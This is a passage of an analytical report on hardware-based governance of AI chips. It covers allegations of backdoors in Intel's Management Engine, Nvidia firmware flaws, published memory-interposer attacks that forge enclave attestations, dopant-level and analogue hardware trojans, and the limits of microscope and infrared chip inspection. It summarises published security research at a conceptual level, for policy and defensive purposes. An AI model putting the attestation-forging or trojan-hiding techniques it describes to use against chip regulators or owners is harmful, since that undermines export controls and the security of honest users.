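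The denial did not persuade the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state. In October 2024 it alleged that Intel had put an NSA backdoor in almost all its processors since 2008 (TechRadar, *China cyber pros say Intel is installing CPU backdoors*). A summary by Geopolitechs identifies the Management Engine as the suspected route. The group called for an official security review of Intel's products, and Intel promised to clarify any concerns with the authorities (Reuters, 2024). China accounted for more than a quarter of Intel's revenue in 2023. In summer 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

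The published research does not support the association's charge. It documents programming and design errors, and the one setting with a known link to the NSA turns most of the engine off. But Intel's secrecy makes the charge hard to refute, because customers who cannot read the code have to rely on Intel's account of what the code does.

An AI chip manufacturer could do better than Intel on some of EFF's demands by documenting its licensing mechanism, opening the design to auditors and keeping it minimal. But it could not let owners disable the mechanism, because smugglers would do so at once and the licence would enforce nothing. Intel, by contrast, could have offered its customers an opt-out and still sold them a useful product.

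### Management processors in Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs already contain privileged processors. The best known is the GPU System Processor, a small core that starts the GPU and manages it while it runs, using firmware that Nvidia signs and distributes with its driver. A firmware licence like Petrie's would probably run on this core or a similar one, so the security of these cores matters more to the debate than that of Intel's Management Engine.

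In November 2021 Nvidia disclosed flaws in an internal microcontroller used in several of its products. One allowed a user who already had elevated privileges to make the microcontroller accept unauthorised code. The possible results included stolen data and a disabled device. In February 2025 the company disclosed two more flaws, in the eight-GPU Hopper boards that AI data centres use. One allowed an intruder with administrator access to the server's management controller to take over the separate controller on the GPU board. The other allowed a customer renting a GPU to put it into a faulty state that stopped it working. Nvidia released updated firmware for both.

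The renter's flaw supports the warning that low-level firmware can give outsiders a way to stop a chip. But like the Viasat attack, it also shows that this danger exists even without a kill switch.

### How far the comparison holds

The engine is far larger than a licence check needs to be. It contains a file system, a web server and a Java virtual machine. Even after enthusiasts removed everything they could from version 11, about 650 kilobytes of firmware remained. The login flaw was in remote management, and Ermolov and Goryachy broke in through code that prepares debugging equipment. A circuit that only verifies signatures and counts operations would need neither remote management nor that debugging code.

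Intel's servers are a rough test of whether leaving features out helps. Many of them run a version of the engine's firmware without AMT, which Intel says the login flaw did not affect. Cisco told CERT/CC that its servers were safe for this reason. But the same server firmware had code-execution flaws in 2017, so leaving out a large feature avoided one large problem but not others.

The boot-ROM flaw is the best evidence against relying on small size alone. It occurred in the permanent start-up stage, the part of the engine that most resembles a fixed-purpose circuit, because two steps were done in the wrong order. Petrie's security blocks would also be permanent and would have to start up in the right order, though their simplicity would make such an error easier to find before manufacture. Petrie's firmware version and the security module that CNAS proposed are closer to the engine in design,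 so Intel's record counts more heavily against them. They might also gain functions over time. Intel kept adding functions once it had a trusted processor in every chipset, and a company or regulator with a security module in every AI chip would have similar reasons to do so.

Intel's severity scores can mislead here because Intel assumes that the owner is the victim. Its 2019 advisory SA-00213 rated the boot-ROM flaw 7.1, well below the login flaw's 9.8, and described an attacker with physical access. An honest owner would worry most about the login flaw, which strangers could use over a network, but a smuggler's customer, who has the chip in hand, would find the boot-ROM flaw more useful.

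The history of attacks using the login flaw is the weakest part of the analogy for opponents. The flaw made it possible to control business computers around the world, and even erase them, and attackers did exploit it. Yet nobody is known to have used it, or any other flaw in the engine, to disable computers on a large scale. One reason is that AMT works only where a company has set it up, whereas a mandatory licence would be active on every chip. Another is that spies such as PLATINUM want the computers they enter to keep working. Wartime attackers may want to disable them, as in the Viasat case, and a state that found a way to stop its rival's AI chips might keep it secret until it had a similar reason to use it.

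## Attacks on secure enclaves and GPU confidential computing

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, protects a customer's code on a rented computer from the company that runs the computer, much as Intel's Management Engine protects Intel's code from a computer's owner. Several governance proposals would use enclaves to produce reports about AI chips that a regulator could trust. In 2025 researchers forged the signed statements behind such reports, using less than $1,000 of equipment. Chip makers replied that their enclaves were never meant to stop an attacker with physical access. Most cloud customers can accept this limit, but it is a problem for governance because the owner of a governed chip always has physical access.

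### What an enclave promises

Suppose a hospital rents a server from the Malaysian cloud provider to analyse patient records. The provider's administrators control the operating system and could normally read anything in the server's memory. With an enclave, the processor blocks all other software, including the operating system, from the hospital's data, and encrypts the data before sending it to the memory modules. The processor also signs an attestation, so the hospital can check that its own program is running in a genuine enclave before it sends any records. Cloud companies like this arrangement too, because they want to host other people's work without having access to it (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, first published by Intel in 2021).

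Intel's original enclave, SGX, was designed to protect individual programs. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Nvidia extended the idea to accelerators with the H100 and calls it confidential computing. The GPU still depends on an enclave on the ordinary processor (the CPU), because the work starts in a virtual machine there. The virtual machine encrypts data and places it in shared memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it.

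Nvidia has published few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of it by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. When the researchers read the whole register space, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but another 1,042 returned other values. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain what these fields do and why they need to stay visible.

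The H100 has two larger gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its memory or the NVLink connections that carry data directly between GPUs. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

### How a remote party checks a GPU

Before trusting the GPU, the hospital's virtual machine runs a program called a verifier. Gu and colleagues describe the check roughly as follows.

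1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. They link the GPU's attestation key to a device key that Nvidia burned into the chip, and link that key to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. The verifier asks Nvidia's servers whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. The report contains 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of components such as firmware and settings.
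4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values from Nvidia.
5. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

The hospital sees none of this directly. It relies on the CPU's attestation to show that an honest verifier checked the GPU and that the same GPU is doing the work. Anyone who can forge the CPU's attestation can therefore also mislead the hospital about the GPU.

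The hospital also has to trust the manufacturers. Nvidia decides which firmware is acceptable, and Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel keeps a copy of the root key from which each processor derives its attestation identity. A state that used attestation reports to verify a treaty would have to trust both companies not to forge one for their own government.

### Which governance proposals need the chain

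O'Gara and colleagues describe several mechanisms that require a chip to sign something with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read. They warn that this reverses the usual aim of chip security, which is to protect users, because here the users may be the attackers.

| Mechanism | What the chip signs | What an owner with the key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | A count of the computation it has done | Report a smaller training run |
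| Workload report | A statement about the data or safety tests used | Claim to have run tests that never took place |
| Location check | A prompt reply to a server's challenge | Answer from another computer in a permitted country |
| Adjustable bandwidth cap | Proof of its identity to other chips | Pass off an unauthorised chip as an authorised one |
| Offline licence (main silicon design) | Nothing | Nothing, because the chip holds no private key |

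Petrie's main silicon design is the exception, but his firmware version is partly exposed, because an owner who could forge the attestation that old licences are used up could stockpile new ones. Policymakers therefore face a trade-off, since reports interfere least with honest owners but rely most on a secret that a dishonest owner must not learn.

### The long record of SGX breaks

Researchers had broken SGX repeatedly by 2020, when *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* reviewed their work. Many of the attacks needed only software. Some exploited the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, which can leave traces of secret data behind. *Util::Lookup* (2021) notes that such attacks forced Intel to publish fixes both in software and in microcode, the processor's updatable internal instructions. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung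 and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the wiring between processor and memory. The researchers could not read the encrypted data, but they could see which addresses a program used, and this pattern alone revealed confidential information. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists later software attacks, including Downfall on SGX in 2023 and others on TDX and SEV-SNP in 2023 and 2024.

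### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 three research projects attacked enclaves through server memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX attestations |
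| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from a program protected by SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. The KU Leuven team that built it had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD had responded with fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that Battering RAM's interposer got past a check for such duplicate addresses that runs only at startup.

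WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. They work because server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt it but can tell when a value repeats. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this to attack the Intel enclave that certifies all the others on a machine. To sign something, that enclave processes a secret number a few bits at a time, looking up an entry in a small table at each step. By matching the encrypted entries, the researchers recovered the number, and from it the signing key, after observing only one signing operation.

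Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated machine that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With the machine's key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on a computer with no enclave running. Earlier work had put the cost of the listening setup for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated test equipment bought second-hand.

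An attacker also needs control of the operating system. That is a real obstacle for a thief in someone else's data centre, but an owner already has that control. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to a news account in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). WireTap took up to 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. WireTap's developers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential, and received the secret seed its members share. They recommended that such networks restrict who can join as a trusted member.

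Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published on the day the TEE.fail attack became public, states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update.

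### Borrowing another computer's GPU

TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's confidential computing only indirectly, though news coverage described it as defeating the enclaves of all three chip makers. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's attestation, fetched a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, and presented it as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then accepted their machine as protected by Nvidia's confidential computing while the work ran with no protection. The researchers did not report extracting a key from a GPU.

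A regulator would be harder to fool this way than a cloud customer such as the hospital. The hospital does not know which GPU should answer, but an export authority could keep a list of serial numbers, so it would see that a borrowed GPU had the wrong identity. Borrowing would not defeat a location check either, because relaying the server's challenge to a distant chip takes time, which makes the chip look further away. To fake a location, the owner would have to copy the GPU's private key to a computer in the right place.

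Workload reports are much more vulnerable. The GPU's attestation does not cover the model the GPU is training, so a statement about the training data or the safety tests would have to come from software in the CPU's enclave. An owner who has the CPU's key can sign any such statement.

A regulator with a list of servers could force an owner to repeat the attack on each one, so TEE.fail is not quite a class break. But the repetition would cost very little compared with the chips. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processors in one server share a single attestation identity, so the owner would need one key per server. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would need 12,500 keys. At 45 minutes each, the work would take 9,375 hours, or about 12 weeks for a team of 20.

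A meter inside the GPU that signed its count with the GPU's own key would be safer. The GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that probing inside the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which would raise the cost of every attack. They do not claim that the key would be safe from attackers with a well-equipped laboratory, and Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

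### When the attacker owns the machine

Users often expect more from enclaves than the manufacturers offer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes enclaves as blocking unauthorised access even by "the physical hardware owner", but Intel and AMD expect data centre operators to keep attackers away from the hardware. Nvidia assumes that an attacker may tamper with the connection between CPU and GPU, or unplug the GPU, but its system still depends on an Intel or AMD enclave. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

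For ordinary customers, the obvious remedy is to find out who has the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attestation does not identify the company hosting the enclave. Several projects try to supply this information. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would prove which data centre hosts a machine, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) would have an organisation vouch for the machine. Some blockchain projects are already adopting such checks, or approving individual processors they know to be in secure places.

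These remedies all depend on an honest host. They would work for a regulator who trusted a large American cloud company but suspected one of its tenants, though they would do nothing about a smuggler's customer, who is the host. They are also circular for location checks, since the regulator would need to know where a chip was before it could trust the location the chip reported.

Enclaves also don't guarantee availability. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can shut the system down at will. An owner can therefore withhold a report instead of forging one, so a reporting scheme would need a penalty for missing reports.

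#### Exposed data and false reports

An enclave flaw matters to governance if it lets a chip's owner deceive the regulator. Gu and colleagues' findings mostly concern the confidentiality of a customer's work. In the H100 they tested, Nvidia's software encrypted the content of commands to the GPU but left details such as their position in the queue readable, and the time a transfer took could reveal its size. A cloud provider might learn something about a customer's work from these leaks, but an owner running its own work would learn nothing new, and the regulator would lose nothing.

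Gu and colleagues warn of attacks that could matter to a regulator. An attacker could reorder, repeat or omit some commands. An attacker could also tamper with the signal confirming that the GPU has erased its memory, which would be a problem for any scheme that relied on proof of deletion. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not assess the path that carries customers' data and programs, because the software that manages it is closed-source.

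A dishonest cloud provider could use TEE.fail to read the hospital's records, while the owner of a governed chip could use it to lie to a regulator without putting anyone else's data at risk. Opponents of on-chip governance can therefore cite the 2025 attacks as strong evidence that owners could evade a reporting scheme. The attacks are only weak evidence that the scheme would endanger honest owners, who can keep strangers away from their own servers.

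### Attacks that no longer need a screwdriver

The distinction between physical and remote attacks became less reliable in 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May, describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server processors. The researchers used a flaw in the chip's firmware decryption to run their own code on its security processor. Weak access controls then let them read a secret seed stored in the chip's fuses. AMD's chips derive the key for each firmware version from this seed, so anyone who has it can sign as though the chip were fully up to date. The stolen seed would still work after a firmware update.

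Such an attack is far more convenient than fitting interposers for an owner with thousands of Milan servers, because a program can repeat it on every machine. It is also more dangerous for honest owners, because an intruder who had taken over a server might use it without entering the building.

Attacks that redirect memory addresses have moved in the same direction. *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes using this technique to break into TrustZone, the protected area of Arm processors, from an ordinary program without control of the operating system's core. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* describes a related attack on Windows. As an interim measure, users of some motherboards can turn on a setting that blocks changes to the chips that describe the memory. This helps users who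 want protection, but an owner who wanted to cheat would leave the setting off.

### The case for better enclaves

Defenders of enclaves reply that manufacturers designed today's products to resist cheaper attacks and knowingly left out stronger protections. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a company that builds on enclaves for the Ethereum blockchain, attributes WireTap and Battering RAM to a lack of demand for high security. It argues that Intel's and AMD's customers will not give up more than a few percent of performance. Flashbots has an interest in maintaining confidence in enclaves, but Intel's own account supports it on this point.

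SGX on personal computers originally mixed a changing value into the encryption on each write to memory, so the same data was encrypted differently each time. It also kept an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checks that let the processor detect whether memory had been altered or replaced with an old copy. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the tree for servers because fetching several of its levels from memory slowed programs down, and each extra level multiplied the protected memory by only eight. Server SGX raised the limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, a 2,048-fold increase that would have required four more levels under the old design.

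Intel acknowledged in the 2021 paper that the server version would not protect the integrity of memory against hardware attacks. The encryption would also keep data secret only from an attacker who saw the ciphertext once, not from one who watched it change. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the second weakness.

Restoring the changing value would stop attackers from matching repeated ciphertexts, and restoring the tree would let the processor detect the redirected addresses in Battering RAM. Neither would hide which addresses a program uses, so the kind of eavesdropping Lee and colleagues demonstrated would still be possible. Both would require new processors. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026, partly because Intel gave up the stronger design for performance reasons. Nobody has shown how much the protections would slow a modern server with a terabyte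 of memory, or whether buyers would accept the slowdown.

Tamper-resistant enclosures would address physical access more directly. Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments* notes that bank cards and similar devices often contain fine wire meshes and sensors that detect interference, while high-performance server enclaves do not. A mesh around a server's processor and memory could erase the keys if someone tried to insert an interposer. But AI accelerators, unlike bank cards, need intensive cooling, which O'Gara and colleagues say could make such enclosures hard to develop. Operators also replace faulty memory modules, and in a sealed server this routine repair would look like an attack. Blaze raised a similar worry about a Clipper chip that would destroy itself.

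Customer demand may improve enclaves even without regulation. AI developers who rent computing power want to keep their model weights from the companies that own the machines, and hardware that prevents those owners from tampering would also make it harder for them to deceive a regulator. A developer that runs its own data centre doesn't have this reason to pay for tamper-resistant chips. A regulator would have to require them, and the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest version that complied.

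## Hidden circuits and checking what a finished chip contains

Publishing the design of a licence check helps only if the factory builds that design. The owner of an AI chip may fear that it contains hidden circuits beyond the published governance logic, such as a second way to stop the chip. The regulator may fear that someone weakened the logic so that the chip runs without a licence. Either alteration would be a hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip's circuits during design or manufacture, which a software update cannot remove.

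Petrie would look for such changes by taking apart and photographing sample chips. Researchers have had fairly good results with this kind of inspection on older chips, but it is much less certain to work on the newest ones. Even when it works, it can show only that a chip matches its design.

### Where a change can enter

A design team describes a chip's logic in code, usually combining its own work with purchased blocks such as memory controllers. Software turns the code into a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer. The factory uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils for printing the layers onto silicon. Other companies may then package and test the chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a post about verifying secure chips, estimates that as many as ten parties can handle a chip between the factory and the buyer.

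| Stage | What an attacker could do | Would comparing the chip with its final layout reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased blocks | Hide a function in a block that the design team buys | No, because the layout includes it |
| Design software | Add circuits while producing the layout | No, for the same reason |
| Layout file, after approval | Add or swap circuits before the factory uses the file | Yes, if inspectors have a clean copy and the change is visible |
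| Masks | Change the shapes that the factory prints | Yes, if the change is visible |
| Fabrication | Change the chemical treatment of the silicon | Only with special imaging |
| Packaging | Substitute a different chip | Yes, if inspectors examine packaged chips |

In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues rank the people who could insert a trojan. The threat scores 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who assembles the purchased blocks, work together. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer is more dangerous than the manufacturer because they know the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit by chance. A manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The scores are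 judgements and give only an order, but they point to a problem for inspection, which is weakest against a dishonest designer.

A chip's circuits can no longer be changed by the time it is packaged, but someone can still swap the whole chip. In 2010 US authorities charged a broker, VisionTech, with selling fake chips, many of them meant for systems such as F-16 radar and the brakes of high-speed trains. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues cite this case in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) as a sign of how a trojan could reach its target. They also wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The demonstrations that follow all come from researchers.

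### Trojans that leave little to find

Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Becker and colleagues changed the dopants in a few transistors without changing any of the wiring. An inverter altered this way, which normally turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, would always output a 1.

They applied the idea to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An outsider normally has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing one of its 128-bit numbers. By fixing most of the generator's internal bits, they could reduce the unpredictable part to any number of bits an attacker chose. With 32 bits, the chance of a correct guess would rise to about 1 in 4.3 billion, and a computer could quickly try every possibility. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's standard tests of randomness. This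 was possible because its last step is encryption, which makes the output look random even when very little of the input varies.

A trojan like this could help a smuggler, since Petrie's main blocks rely on random numbers to stop owners from reusing licences. It might be easier to spot in these blocks, though, because as Petrie describes them, they send out their random numbers unencrypted. The authoriser could therefore notice that most of the bits never changed.

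A dopant trojan can alter only existing circuits, so it is hard to give it a complicated trigger. Yang, Hicks and colleagues point out in *A2* (2016) that ordinary testing is therefore more likely to expose it. Their own trojan has a trigger but needs only one extra gate, which an attacker at the factory could place in an empty part of the finished layout. The gate contains a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and slowly leaks it. In normal use the wire rarely switches, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. A specially written program can switch the wire rapidly until the capacitor fills, and the gate then changes one stored bit that determines whether a program has full privileges.

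Yang and colleagues had a processor made with this trojan inside. An ordinary program could take full control of the processor, while a varied set of benchmark programs never triggered the trojan. The processor was a simple open-source design, far smaller than an AI chip. The attack also requires someone to run the right program on the chip. A smuggler's customer could easily do this, but a state that wanted to sabotage an honest company's chips would have to get its program onto them, perhaps by renting time from a cloud provider.

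### Comparing a chip with its design file

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of inspection and covers chips at four process sizes. Manufacturers label these sizes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser chips. The researchers' red team imitated trojans by editing the design files of real chips so that chip and file no longer matched. It made ten changes per chip, four that looked like added circuits and six that looked like replaced ones. Their blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell (a small ready-made circuit, such as an inverter) with the file.

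| Process size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours for 2.1 mm² |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours for 1.8 mm² |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours for 1.1 mm² |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours for 1.0 mm² |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, which were few enough to check by hand, and many were caused by dust or debris. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which had the poorest images, so it is unclear whether a better microscope would have caught them.

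Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They compared only the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. It cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm because the software mistook bright specks for vias.

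But the reanalysis also showed that a cleverer red team could have escaped detection. Designers take cells from a library that goes with the factory's process, and in all four libraries Dorschel and colleagues found cells that look the same or almost the same but do different things. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical dot patterns. In most such pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. A sharper image of the same kind would not distinguish identical patterns. Imaging that shows the dopants might, but the researchers expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

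To show what such a swap could do, they designed a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture it. A licence check also has a yes-or-no result, so a few swaps might make one of Petrie's blocks accept any licence. A smuggler's accomplice would have to repeat the change in thousands of blocks, and one visible mistake could reveal the tampering. Scattering the blocks therefore protects the regulator against tampering more than it protects the chip's owner against a secret kill switch, which might need only one location.

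Designers can address the problem of lookalike cells by excluding some cell types from a chip. Dorschel and colleagues barred nine cell types from their 28 nm design, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert the barred cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design.

#### What changes on an AI chip

Petrie notes that manufacturers make AI accelerators at process sizes below 7 nm, while the 2023 images cover nothing smaller than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as sizes shrink. This is plausible, but they base it on only one 28 nm library.

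Large chips also take a long time to photograph. At the 28 nm chip's rate of about 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph an 800 mm² chip, roughly the size of an H100. Finer features would need more detailed images, which take longer. Faster settings give up detail. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times ranging from a few minutes to almost 31 days for the same 2.25 mm² chip.

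The regulator's job is much smaller than that of an owner who suspects a hidden circuit and has to search the whole chip. If Petrie's blocks fill 0.5% of an H100-sized chip, the regulator would have to photograph about 4 mm², which would take six days at the same rate. The regulator would still have to check the connections around the blocks in case a path avoided them.

### Infrared inspection

Inspections that destroy a chip cannot verify the one the owner will use. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a conference talk, gives this as the reason why publishing a design is necessary but far from enough. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang has been developing a way around this problem. His method, described in *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), aims to check chips after manufacturers have built them into finished products. Silicon is transparent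 to short-wave infrared light, so a camera can image a chip through its back without damaging it.

The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, and metal blocks the view of the wiring above them. The images can still rule out some large changes. Huang's blog post *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) lists a completely different chip, extra memory for recording data, and hidden permanent memory of more than a few hundred bits. Flashbots says a digital trigger waiting for one particular 64-bit value needs over 400 transistors, which may be enough to see. The A2 trojan's single gate would probably be missed, and Flashbots expects dopant changes to be among the hardest to detect.

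According to Flashbots, it is unclear how well infrared inspection works at the smallest process sizes. It also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, so a tamper-proof enclosure that could protect an AI chip's keys from its owner would also stop the owner from inspecting the chip this way. X-rays can produce a detailed three-dimensional image of a chip without destroying it, but the best results need a particle accelerator.

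### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large batch is altered and that inspectors take apart *n* chips chosen at random. The chance that they miss every altered chip is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they need

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

If 1% of the chips are altered, they need to sample 299, and if one in 10,000 is altered, about 30,000. At, say, $30,000 a chip, the first sample would cost $9 million and the second $900 million.

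The smaller sample suits the regulator quite well, because the 10,000 unlocked chips that Petrie wants to prevent would be 1% of a production run of a million. Nine million dollars is very little next to the value of a million chips. Microscope time is a bigger obstacle than money. Photographing only the licence blocks on 299 chips would take one microscope about five years, or ten microscopes six months. Photographing the entire chips would take one microscope about a thousand years.

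All of this assumes inspectors recognise an altered chip when they see one. If they do so only half the time, they need to examine 598 chips instead of 299. If the attacker used cells that look identical to the originals, inspectors won't find the change however many chips they examine.

If an attacker has changed the masks, every chip printed from them carries the trojan, so carefully tearing down one chip is as useful as tearing down a thousand. A large sample helps catch an attacker who alters only some chips, for example by using a second set of masks for one batch or by swapping chips during packaging.

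#### One customer's shipment

An attacker who alters only some chips will probably not spread them evenly. Suppose a factory makes a million chips and someone alters only the 1,000 bound for a foreign defence ministry. A random sample of 299 from the whole run has a 26% chance of including an altered chip. If inspectors draw their sample only from other customers' chips, or before anyone alters the chips, the chance is zero.

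The ministry could take apart some of its own chips. If all 1,000 chips in its order are altered, taking apart one is enough to find the trojan, provided that it is visible. If only ten are altered, the ministry would have to destroy about 260 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. Ten altered chips could be enough for a spy to steal data, but they would be of little use as a kill switch because the other 990 would keep running.

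A regulator cannot rely on the customer in this way. A smuggler's front company that had arranged to get unlocked chips would be unlikely to hand them over for inspection, so inspectors would have to choose their sample before delivery.

Flashbots suggests assigning chips at random, both to inspectors and to buyers. A corrupt factory employee then couldn't steer altered chips to a particular victim or accomplice. Manufacturers would have to pool their customers' orders, and someone could still swap chips after the draw, but the idea directly addresses the main weakness of sampling.

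### Making a chip that rivals can inspect

An inspector who reports a trojan also has to convince other people. The evidence is a set of photographs and a ruined chip that can no longer use its key to prove which chip it was. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, suggests doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount. It also suggests slipping altered chips into the sample to catch lazy inspectors. The manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, which creates a risk of its own.

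Rival states could go further and take chips apart together. If American and Chinese experts chose the sample jointly and watched each other work, each side would have a strong motive to find anything the other had planted, and neither could easily claim later that the photographs came from a different chip.

But both sides would need the layout to compare with the photographs. Factories keep their cell libraries secret, and their contracts usually prevent designers from publishing layouts made from those libraries. Flashbots proposes that a factory could show the layout to a committee, which would vouch for the match. One honest member would be enough to expose a lie, but the factory would choose the members. The problem is worse for a leading AI chip, because the United States restricts its sale to China and would be very unlikely to let Chinese experts study the complete layout.

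#### Small, repeated blocks

Both sides might be able to agree on checking only the governance logic, which could be public even if the rest of the chip stayed secret. Petrie's blocks are small enough for several independent teams to check completely. Because there are thousands of copies, inspectors could also compare them and look for any that differ, and could average many copies to remove noise, as Dorschel and colleagues did.

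But some of Petrie's protections against other attacks would make inspection harder. Each extra type of block is another layout to check, and inspectors would have to distinguish the security transistors from the essential circuits beside them. Comparing copies would also fail if someone had altered the original block before the designers copied it.

#### A separate chip

Another option is to move the governance logic off the accelerator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose an open-source security processor that sits between the accelerator and everything else and can block or encrypt the data passing between them. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both chips. Owners could compile the processor's firmware themselves from the public code, and random inspections would help secure the supply chain. Rivals could take this processor apart together without seeing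 the accelerator's layout.

The separate chip could use an older process size, where inspection works better, but a completely open layout would require a very old one. When Flashbots surveyed the field, the most advanced process with an open cell library was 130 nm. A chip made at 130 nm instead of 28 nm could cost 20 times as much and be five to ten times worse in power or speed. That might be tolerable for a chip that only checks licences, but it would be a serious handicap for one that has to examine all the data going to and from a modern accelerator. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they say more research is needed to show whether it can be secure enough without hurting performance too much.

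Chips made with older, larger processes are also easier to attack because, as Flashbots notes, dense circuits are harder to probe. Moving to a larger process size would therefore help both inspectors and smugglers. A 28 nm chip might be a reasonable compromise, especially if its designers avoided the lookalike cells.

Even a perfect security processor would leave the accelerator unexamined. The owner would have to trust the accelerator's maker, but owners already do, so the proposal is no worse in this respect. However, the accelerator would need some new parts. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could contain many microscopic fuses that would blow and permanently disable it if someone tampered with the enclosure. An owner worried about kill switches would most want to inspect those fuses, but they would be on the accelerator, which outsiders could not see inside.

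### A faithful copy of a bad design

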